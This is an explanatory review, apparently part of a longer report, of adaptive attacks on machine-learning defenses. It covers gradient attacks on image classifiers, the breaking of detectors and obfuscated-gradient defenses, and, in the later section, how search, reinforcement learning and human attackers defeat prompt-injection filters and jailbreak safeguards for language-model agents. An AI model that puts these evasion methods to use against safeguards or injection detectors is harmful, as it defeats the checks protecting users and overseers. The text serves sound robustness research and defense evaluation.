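# Adaptive attacks on machine-learning defenses, and what they show about static defenders

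## What is an adaptive attack, and what is a static defender?

An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense it faces. A static defender is a defense whose behavior does not change in response to attacks, such as a spam filter that nobody retrains. An adaptive attacker can adjust after each failed attempt and try again, while a static defender keeps applying the same rules.

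People who expect the attacker to win often point to machine learning, where researchers have attacked many defenses and published the results. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, reported that few defenses had withstood adaptive attacks, and that other researchers had quickly shown most defense papers to be wrong. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve recent defenses of language models. The designers of most of these defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

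The question matters outside the laboratory because some proposals rely on many limited AI services to guard society against a more general and hostile AI agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described advanced AI as a range of services, and *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence* (Alexander, 2019) considered whether such services might help against rogue AIs. A guard like this might be static, fixed-purpose (built for one task) or bounded (limited in resources, scope of action or running time), and it can have any one of these properties without the others.

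### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Most of the evidence concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, or malware or safe files. A typical classifier computes a score for each category from the numbers that make up the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and outputs the category with the highest score. A detector with only two categories needs one score and a threshold. Engineers train a classifier by running many labeled examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the scores mostly match the labels. Then they measure its accuracy on new examples from the same source, which is a fair test as long as nobody chooses the examples to cause errors.

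Spammers choose their inputs to get past a filter. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of this problem to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter (one that adds up a weighted score) while keeping the message readable.

Interest grew a great deal after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep neural networks, which had recently become the best image classifiers. They took photographs that the network AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label they chose. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labeled every altered picture "ostrich". The average change over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and a person can hardly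 tell the altered picture from the original. They named these inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that someone alters on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, whether or not the change is visible.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A claim that a classifier resists attack means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. An attacker could want any wrong answer or a specific one. A malware author, for example, benefits only when a malicious file is classified as safe.

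For images, researchers usually confine the attacker to a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a stated distance, epsilon (ε), of the original. Under the distance measure used most often below, ε is the most any single pixel may change. Carlini and colleagues concede that this rule matches real threats poorly, since a malware author has no reason to keep changes small as long as the program still runs. They defend it as a well-defined exercise, arguing that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer limits.

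Attackers can have different levels of access to a model. With white-box access, the attacker sees the whole model, including its weights. With score access, the attacker can submit inputs and read the output scores, and with decision-only access, the attacker sees only the final answer. Less access slows an attack but doesn't necessarily stop it. Carlini and colleagues point to the Boundary Attack, a decision-only method that often finds changes about as small as those found by the best white-box attacks, though it needs many more queries. An attacker without the weights can also train a stand-in model, attack that, and try the result on the real target. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that a threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and submit queries. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the security engineering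 rule of assuming that the enemy knows the design.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts or target tasks on which the attacker gets the intended result. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. A better attack can lower this figure but not raise it, so a published robust accuracy of 50% means at most 50%.

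### How a gradient attack works

Engineers train a classifier by computing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is, and changing each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. They find these directions from the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. An attacker can do the same calculation on the input, holding the weights fixed and finding whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss.

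Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input, L is the loss on the correct label, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by the full allowance ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, ε was set to a quarter of the full brightness range. A maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily after a change of this size.

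A single large step assumes that the loss goes on rising in a straight line, and in a deep network it may not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each one as

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL)]

The attacker starts at a random point inside the ball, computes the gradient there, and moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel moves outside the ball, the projection Π moves it back to the edge. For example, if ε is 8 brightness levels and a pixel's original value is 100, the projection changes a value of 110 to 108. The attacker then computes the gradient at the new point and repeats the process until the loss stops rising.

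To test whether PGD finds the worst input in the ball, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The loss leveled off after a few steps, and the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated worse points could exist. These results are good evidence about the networks they tested, but they don't show how well PGD works against a defense that distorts the gradient.

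Gradient attacks with a projection step predate the work on deep image networks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented at a 2013 conference) describes attacks on detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords in a file's structure. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF, but removing them risks corrupting the file, so the threat model allowed only additions, up to a cap. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector.

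### A linear detector with 1,000 inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the large effect of tiny changes to the number of inputs. For example, a detector might multiply each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, add up the results, and flag the item if the total exceeds a threshold. Each weight is either 0.1 or -0.1, and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.01.

One change moves the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is negligible. But an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can raise the inputs with negative weights and lower the ones with positive weights, so that all 1,000 changes push the score down, by a total of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0. In general the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the size of each change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift grows with n even if ε stays the same.

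If a coin flip decides the direction of each change, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net change grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs that each shift the score by 0.001, it is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03.

Suppose a malicious file scores 0.5 above the threshold. The aligned attack lowers the score below the threshold with room to spare. A random change would have to move the score about 16 times further than random changes typically do. The chance of that is below one in 10⁵⁴ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of this kind. A tester could try a billion random changes on this detector, see no failure, and report that it is secure.

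Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier with d inputs, a change in a random direction must be roughly √d times larger than the best-aimed change to flip the answer. With 1,000 inputs the factor is about 32, so if the best-aimed change has size 0.03, a random one must have size about 1.0. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries do not curve too sharply.

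Real networks show the same pattern, though less cleanly. Szegedy and colleagues found that optimized changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel made each of two small digit-recognition networks misclassify every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Goodfellow and colleagues tried training on noise as a remedy. A network trained on images with random +ε or −ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network.

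An attack prepared against a different model works better than noise, but it can mislead a tester in the same way. Suppose the attacker has studied another detector whose weights agree in sign with the target's on 600 of the 1,000 inputs. Then 600 of the changes lower the target's score and 400 raise it, for a net drop of 0.2. The file that started 0.5 above the threshold stays flagged and the detector passes the test, although an attack aligned with the target's own weights would lower the score by 1.0. Among the networks of Szegedy and colleagues, images altered to fool one of the two small networks fooled it every time but fooled the other, a slightly larger version, only 6.6% of the time. For other pairs of models the figure ranged from 2% to 87.1%, so a tester can learn very little from borrowed attacks about what a tailored one would do.

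### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and static defenders

The borrowed attack is static, meaning the attacker chooses it in advance and does not change it in response to the defense. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to such attacks "necessary but not sufficient". A defense is robust only if no attack within the threat model works, and a failed attack shows only that this particular attack does not work.

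An attack can be partly adaptive. PGD computes gradients on the model it attacks, so in one sense it responds to the defense. But its usual settings come from experience with other models, and if it is run unchanged, it may stall for reasons unrelated to security. A fully adaptive attacker asks why the attack failed and rebuilds it accordingly, as Biggio and colleagues did with their PDF detectors. Against neural networks, their plain gradient attack mostly stopped after a few steps because the score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary. This made the networks look much more robust than the linear detectors. The researchers then added a term that drew each file toward the features of legitimate files, and the attack began to work on the same networks.

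Language models have no natural perturbation ball, since small changes in wording can greatly alter the output, and Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable on text. The attacker's goals differ too. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its developer meant it to refuse, and the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts against its user's instructions. In both cases, adaptive attackers repeatedly try a wording, observe the response and revise. Another language model, an automated search or a person can do the revising without seeing the target model's weights.

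The defenders in this literature are static almost by design, because a team publishes a model or a recipe and attackers study it afterwards. A defense that draws new random numbers for every input is also static, because the way it draws them does not depend on the attacks. Commercial spam filter makers, by contrast, adapted to attacks. Biggio and Roli recount how spammers in 2005 began hiding their messages inside attached images. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that reads text in pictures. Spammers then added visual noise to defeat that software, and filter makers trained new classifiers on the look of the images.

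## How did image-classifier defenses fare once attackers adapted to them?

The results below mostly come from three standard image datasets: MNIST (digits), CIFAR-10 (60,000 small color pictures of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand categories). Unless otherwise noted, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

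### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed defensive distillation, which changes how a classifier network is trained. The network's last step, the softmax, turns each category's raw score, called a logit, into a probability by raising e to the power of the logit and dividing by the sum of these values over all categories. Dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before this step can soften the probabilities. Defensive distillation trains one network with T set to a value such as 100, then uses its probabilities as the labels for training a second network at the same temperature. The second network is then used with T set back to 1.

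Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network and shrank the gradients attackers use by a factor of 10³⁰.

The gradients shrink because a network trained at T = 100 needs logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. If an ordinary two-category network gives the right answer a logit 10 higher than the wrong one, the wrong answer has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005. In the distilled network, the gap is about 1,000 and the probability about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. Small changes to the picture leave it at zero, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't move the boundary between the categories, which still lies where the two logits are equal.

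In July 2016 Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defense also withstood FGSM. The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke it. The attack that distillation had stopped sets a few pixels to fully black or fully white, choosing them by their effect on the logits. Using logits avoids zero gradients, but the attack treats a logit's move from −100 to −90, which barely affects any probability, the same as a move from 10 to 0, which affects them a great deal. This matters more when logits are larger, and Carlini and Wagner found that distillation had increased their average total size from 5.8 to 482.

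Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST, the success rate against distilled networks rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and the attack changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner admit that this comparison isn't quite fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

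A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the same two researchers presented three new attacks that succeeded every time on networks with and without distillation. The version that later studies used most looks for a changed picture x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second, ℓ, measures how far the logit of the attacker's target category is below the highest other logit. The attacker searches for the value of c that gives the smallest successful change. Because ℓ uses logits, the softmax can't flatten it.

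### Ten detectors

Because adversarial examples were hard to classify correctly, several groups tried to detect them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They first assumed an attacker unaware of the detector, and used their own attack in place of the weaker ones most designers had tried. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported. One that caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10 caught 81% of the new ones, and it also wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

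Once the attacker had full knowledge of each of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits.

One detector added an eleventh category to the network, for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner took the extra category into account, their attacks succeeded every time, and their changes to the images had to grow by only about 10% on average. They also tested an attacker who knew the method but not the weights and trained a copy on a separate half of the data. Images that fooled the copy fooled the real detector 98% of the time.

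Another detector used principal component analysis, which writes each picture as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the collection. Adversarial digits contained far more of the patterns that vary least than real digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black frame around every MNIST digit. Its pixels are almost always zero, and standard attacks changed them slightly. An attacker can avoid those patterns. On CIFAR-10, which has no such frame, adversarial and real pictures did not differ in this way.

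One detector forced the attacker to make larger changes to pictures of digits. It checks how closely a picture's internal representation matches those of training pictures with the same label. Carlini and Wagner got past it by adding a penalty for unusual representations to their attack formula, but the average change nearly doubled, from 2.05 to 3.81 in straight-line distance, and a person could begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even without a tailored attack, because 80% of the time it rated the adversarial picture as more typical than the original.

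Adapting an attack to a defense took some skill. One detector, which ran the network many times with random parts switched off, caught 60% of the examples from the first attack tailored to it. The attack's formula combined quantities of very different sizes, and no weighting could balance them, so the attackers had to write a new formula. A designer who stopped after the first attack would have reported that the defense partly worked.

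In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked several combinations of detectors, including one whose components were designed to work together, and found them not much stronger than the individual detectors.

### Nine defenses from one conference

By 2018 designers routinely tested defenses against repeated gradient steps, and new defenses seemed to survive them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to resist a white-box attacker but came with no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design gave a gradient attack no useful direction to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. They could not reduce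 the claimed robustness of the other two, which both used adversarial training (training on adversarial examples).

A defense can obfuscate gradients in several ways. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, numerical errors can make it wrong, and randomness makes it different on every run. A defense that repeatedly feeds an image through a network can make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow without limit. None of these methods removes the adversarial examples, just as distillation didn't move the boundary between categories.

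An attack is not working properly if it fails any of these checks. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step. An attacker who sees the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, since they can ignore the weights. With no limit on the change, an attack should always succeed. If random guessing inside the perturbation ball finds adversarial examples, a gradient attack should find them too.

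#### Getting past a step with no gradient

The standard way to get around rounding and similar steps is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A gradient calculation runs the input through the classifier to get the scores (the forward pass), then works back from the scores to find how each part of the input affects them (the backward pass). In BPDA, the attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass but replaces the troublesome step on the backward pass with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. If the step's output is close to its input, the replacement can simply return its input unchanged, which gives it a slope of 1.

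For example, the linear detector from the previous section has 1,000 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. It scores a malicious file 0.5 above the threshold, and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. The defender now rounds every input to the nearest tenth before passing it to the detector.

Rounding to one decimal place turns both 0.37 and 0.3701 into 0.4, so the gradient is zero. PGD then leaves the input unchanged, and a tester would report that rounding had made the detector secure.

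With BPDA, the attacker treats the slope of the rounding step as 1 on the backward pass, so the gradient for each input is its weight. As before, the attacker lowers inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, each by 0.01. Most inputs still round to the same tenth, but if the inputs are spread evenly, about one in ten, or 100 of them, crosses a rounding boundary. Each of these jumps by 0.1 and lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The total drop is 100 × 0.01 = 1.0, the same as without rounding, which leaves the file 0.5 below the threshold.

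Rounding helps if the inputs are far from the rounding boundaries. Pixels that are pure black or pure white don't cross a boundary when they change by 0.01, so no attack within the limit can change their rounded values. This protection is real because it doesn't depend on hiding the gradient.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA against a defense that rounds and compresses ImageNet pictures. Accuracy fell to 0%, though the defense's strongest variant had kept over 60% in its designers' tests. Another defense, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training. When the attack used a smooth approximation of the encoding, these fell to 0% and 30%. The 30% is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the designers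 had trained the network against their own weaker attack.

BPDA also worked against PixelDefend, which cleans each input using a model of what normal pictures look like. Its designers had thought that calculating a gradient through the long cleaning process would take too much computation. The attack reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

#### Averaging over randomness

The usual answer to a randomized defense is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The attacker runs the defense several times on the same picture, with new random choices each time, computes the gradient of each run, and takes a step in the direction of the average:

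g = (1/n) · [∇L(f(t₁(x))) + … + ∇L(f(tₙ(x)))]

Here t₁ to tₙ are the random changes that the defense makes in n runs, f is the classifier and L is the loss. Part of each gradient comes from that run's random choices, and the rest is common to all the runs. When the attacker averages ten runs, the random parts partly cancel and shrink by a factor of about √10, or 3, while the common part stays the same size. The attacker does this at every step and ends with a picture that fools the classifier for most random choices, including ones the attacker never saw.

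A defense that randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of random choices. The designers had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy to 0% with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over a defense's random choices. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Averaging ten gradients per step also reduced accuracy to 0% against a defense that randomly switched off parts of the network.

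The partial success came against Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the closest picture that a generator network can produce. BPDA lowered its accuracy to 55%. The generator could produce adversarial examples, but the defense's imperfect search for the closest picture made them ineffective.

### Thirteen defenses whose designers mostly knew better

Almost no designers tested their defenses against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defenses, chosen from three leading conferences to represent different ideas, and showed that every one was less robust than originally claimed. Ten of the thirteen papers had included a proper adaptive test. The designers of twelve defenses replied and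 confirmed the results.

The defenses in the table below all classify CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Defense | How it works | Accuracy under designers' attacks | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Many networks each predict one digit of a code | 57% | under 5% |
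| Ensemble diversity (changes up to 0.01) | Trains several networks to differ on wrong answers | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other pictures | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Same | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with separate classifier | One detector per category rejects suspicious pictures | 30% | 11% |
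| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | Same detectors also choose the category | 55% | 37% |

Some defenses kept an accuracy above zero. Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show that the original tests were inadequate, and several of these defenses contain networks that are somewhat robust on their own. Mixup inference, for example, ended within two points of the 42.5% accuracy its underlying network achieves alone. ME-Net with adversarial training ended below the 40% or more that the same kind of network reaches with adversarial training alone.

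Detectors fared no better. One adds noise to each picture and flags it if the classifier's scores shift in an unusual way. Its designers claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks. Ordinary attacks leave a picture either very close to the boundary between categories, where noise changes the answer, or very far past it, where the confidence is unusually high. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a small change that gave the picture the same logits as an ordinary picture from another category. The detector caught only 17% of these attacks, and none after the researchers also averaged over the noise.

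### Why the designers' own adaptive tests failed

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, so the designers could have found most of these attacks themselves. Some had stopped testing too early. Ensemble diversity's designers, for example, ran PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running more steps cut it further, to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250. Making three attempts per picture lowered it to 7%. Repeated runs of a different kind of attack, which starts from a wrongly labeled picture and works back toward the original, lowered it to 0%. The designers had also tried several other attacks, but these were close relatives of PGD and failed for the same reason.

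Some designers tested their defenses with attacks that optimized the wrong quantity. In the detectors-only version of asymmetrical adversarial training, each category has a detector, and the category with the highest score wins. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong categories. If the right category scores 5 and the best wrong one scores 2, adding 3 to both counts as progress for this attack, but the right category still wins, 8 to 5. Tramèr and colleagues instead took each wrong category in turn and tried to raise its score relative to the highest score. They had at first expected this defense to hold, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right."

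Some designers mishandled randomness even though they knew about it. ME-Net's designers used BPDA but did not average over the random deletions, and restarting the attack many times didn't make up for this. The designers of mixup inference averaged only the final images from several failed attacks. Averaging the gradients at every step of the attack reduced accuracy almost to that of the undefended network.

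Some defenses were tested with attacks that were too complicated to work. The designers of one detector, which ran two checks on each image, added four goals together in one formula with hardly any way to balance them. Their version of PGD also left out the sign function, so its steps became tiny wherever the gradient was tiny. It succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and 32% with another, although the two losses usually give results within a few points of each other. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an image that the network misclassified with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. This simpler attack cut accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

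In other cases the designers misread a warning sign. The error-correcting codes defense kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. That is enough to turn any picture solid gray, so no classifier can do much better than guess, and the attack must have been failing. The designers cited the graph of these results as evidence of robustness. The attack failed because of a numerically unstable calculation at the end of the network, which Tramèr and colleagues removed.

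"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that an attack must be tailored to the defense. It offers an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem" that, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but remains vulnerable to others. A designer who tests a new defense with an adaptive attack made for an earlier one is therefore running a static attack, however well it worked against the earlier defense.

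### Can the test be automated?

A tool that runs a strong set of attacks by default would at least catch careless errors. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced one called AutoAttack. It runs two versions of PGD that need no manual settings and two other kinds of attack, FAB and Square Attack, and counts a classifier as robust on an image only if all four fail. The variety matters because some classifiers almost completely defeat one or another of these attacks, but in the paper's tests at least one always worked well.

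AutoAttack became a common test of these defenses. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to score more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model, in case a tailored attack lowers it further than AutoAttack does.

AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and against two of them it succeeded only partly where their attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every defense, so it can expose defenses that their designers tested too little, but a good score against it doesn't show that a defense would survive an attacker who studied that defense.

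### Sabre, and the same mistakes again

Sabre, a defense that filters noise out of an input before classifying it, appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. Its designers reported that the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 29% against the previous best defense.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed that some of the results reported for the defense Sabre were impossible. Sabre appeared to be about 93% accurate even when the attacker could turn every picture gray. On a set of speech recordings, its accuracy rose from 83.57% with no attack to 95.68% under the PGD attack. Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist for testing defenses and images of the Sabre paper's results, and it found both problems.

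The paper described Sabre as fully differentiable, so an ordinary gradient calculation would work. But the test code wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced an accurate gradient with a rough one. When Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy under attack fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The designers then released three revised versions, and he broke each with a tiny change to the code:

- The next version added a rounding step that the paper had not described, with a smooth substitute whose gradient pointed the wrong way. With BPDA around this step, the attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, though on a model Carlini had to train himself.
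- Another version, in late May 2024, rounded inputs to eight levels with no substitute at all. Its gradient was zero and its apparent accuracy was 90%. Carlini ignored the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the final test, and accuracy fell to 0%.
- The last version, in June, had no rounding. PGD now raised its accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of the steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

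On MNIST, the second version of Sabre rounded every pixel to pure black or white, and the attack succeeded on only 21% of digits. Rounding can give real protection like this when pixel values are far from the threshold between black and white. But researchers had reported in 2017 that an attack succeeded on just 13% of digits with rounding alone, so Sabre's other parts seem to have weakened the defense.

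In their reply, the designers said they had understood an adaptive attack to mean picking the best of several existing attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. They also argued that a gray picture might defeat the classifier in theory even if no attack method finds it. Carlini answered that anyone can study a defense once it is published, and that hundreds of papers already describe defenses that resist a fixed list of attacks.

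### The record in 2026

Newer defenses still lose much of their claimed robustness. One of them, AAA-sine, tries to mislead attackers who can see only a classifier's scores by altering those scores. Its designers had claimed that it resisted adaptive attacks. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes an attack that alternates between lowering the loss until progress stops and raising it for a while. This reduced the defense's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

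Some designers now report how much adaptive attacks weaken their own defenses. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) proposes a defense for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and tests it with an attack that also tries to avoid triggering the defense's detector. The result depends heavily on how much weight the attack gives to this second goal. Under attack, the defended model's accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6% with no weight, 27.2% with a weight of 0.1, and 34.7% with a weight of 1, which made the attack focus too much on the detector. A designer who had tried only the largest weight would have overstated the defended model's accuracy by more than seven points. The 27.2% is still far above the undefended model's 0.3%, but it comes from the designers' own attack.

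Simple defenses for AI agents that read web pages as images also did worse against attackers who knew about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple clean-up steps on 60 pages. With JPEG compression, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already beaten on photographs in 2018, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defense and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

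## Did defenses of language models fare any better?

Most published defenses of language models failed as the image defenses had, often for the simpler reason that their designers had tested them only against old attacks. Large developers' safeguards for their commercial models have done better. They make attacks slower and more expensive, although expert testers still get past them.

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a simulation in which an AI agent works for a user in settings such as a bank, a travel site or an office chat. The agent uses software tools to read emails, files and reviews, and an attacker has planted instructions in one of them. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions, for example by emailing a stranger. AgentDojo's default test is static because its attack texts are fixed. For jailbreaks, researchers often use HarmBench, a list of harmful requests.

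### Twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues found two common flaws in earlier tests of language-model defenses. Some designers reused lists of attacks that had worked on older models. Others ran a general-purpose attack program with little computing power and without adapting it to the defense. The researchers considered these tests worse than those of image defenses a decade earlier.

They attacked the twelve defenses with four methods of repeated trial and revision.

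- Gradient search uses the model's weights to estimate which changes of wording would help. The researchers used it on only one defense.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to be the attacker. The attacker proposes a text, sees the response and a score, and revises over five rounds. Training then reinforces whatever scored well.
- Evolutionary search has one language model rewrite the most promising attempts while another grades the results from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries for each scenario.
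- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows AgentDojo results for the seven defenses that can be wrapped around any model. Except in the last column, the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | How it works | User tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Evolutionary search succeeds | Same search, GPT-5 Mini agent |
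|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text to show what the model should trust | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier looks for attacks | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | Classifier looks for attacks | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
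| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | Classifier looks for attacks | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The static attack never succeeded against the GPT-5 Mini agent, with or without a defense, but the search beat the undefended agent 75% of the time. A tester who ran only the static attack would have concluded that the agent needed no protection.

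Three of the other defenses train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ, which guards against prompt injection, and against Circuit Breakers, which guards against jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with early work on images, where training on attacks prepared in advance gave little protection against new ones. Training worked better when engineers generated fresh attacks throughout.

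RPO adds a protective instruction, optimized against known jailbreaks, to the prompt. Attacks using gradient search beat it 96% of the time, and those using reinforcement learning 98%.

The last defense, Data Sentinel, relies on a secret, as MELON does. It asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags the text if the detector fails. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. A reinforcement-learning attack evaded it in every case and made the protected model perform, with over 80% accuracy, a different task from the one assigned.

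MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes that action to the outside text. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew its design. Keeping the design secret would therefore have lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points.

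#### Where the attacks did less well

PIGuard held up best among the filters, but the agent completed only 39% of its user tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. A filter that blocks a lot of text will stop some attacks along with legitimate work. The researchers doubted that the filters would remain even modestly robust if tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

GPT-5 Mini also resisted better than the other models. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to overcome it, but they did not test this. Most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so any gain would probably require many separate searches rather than longer ones.

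They also left out defenses such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The twelve defenses they tested all depend on a model recognizing or resisting hostile text.

### People against automated search

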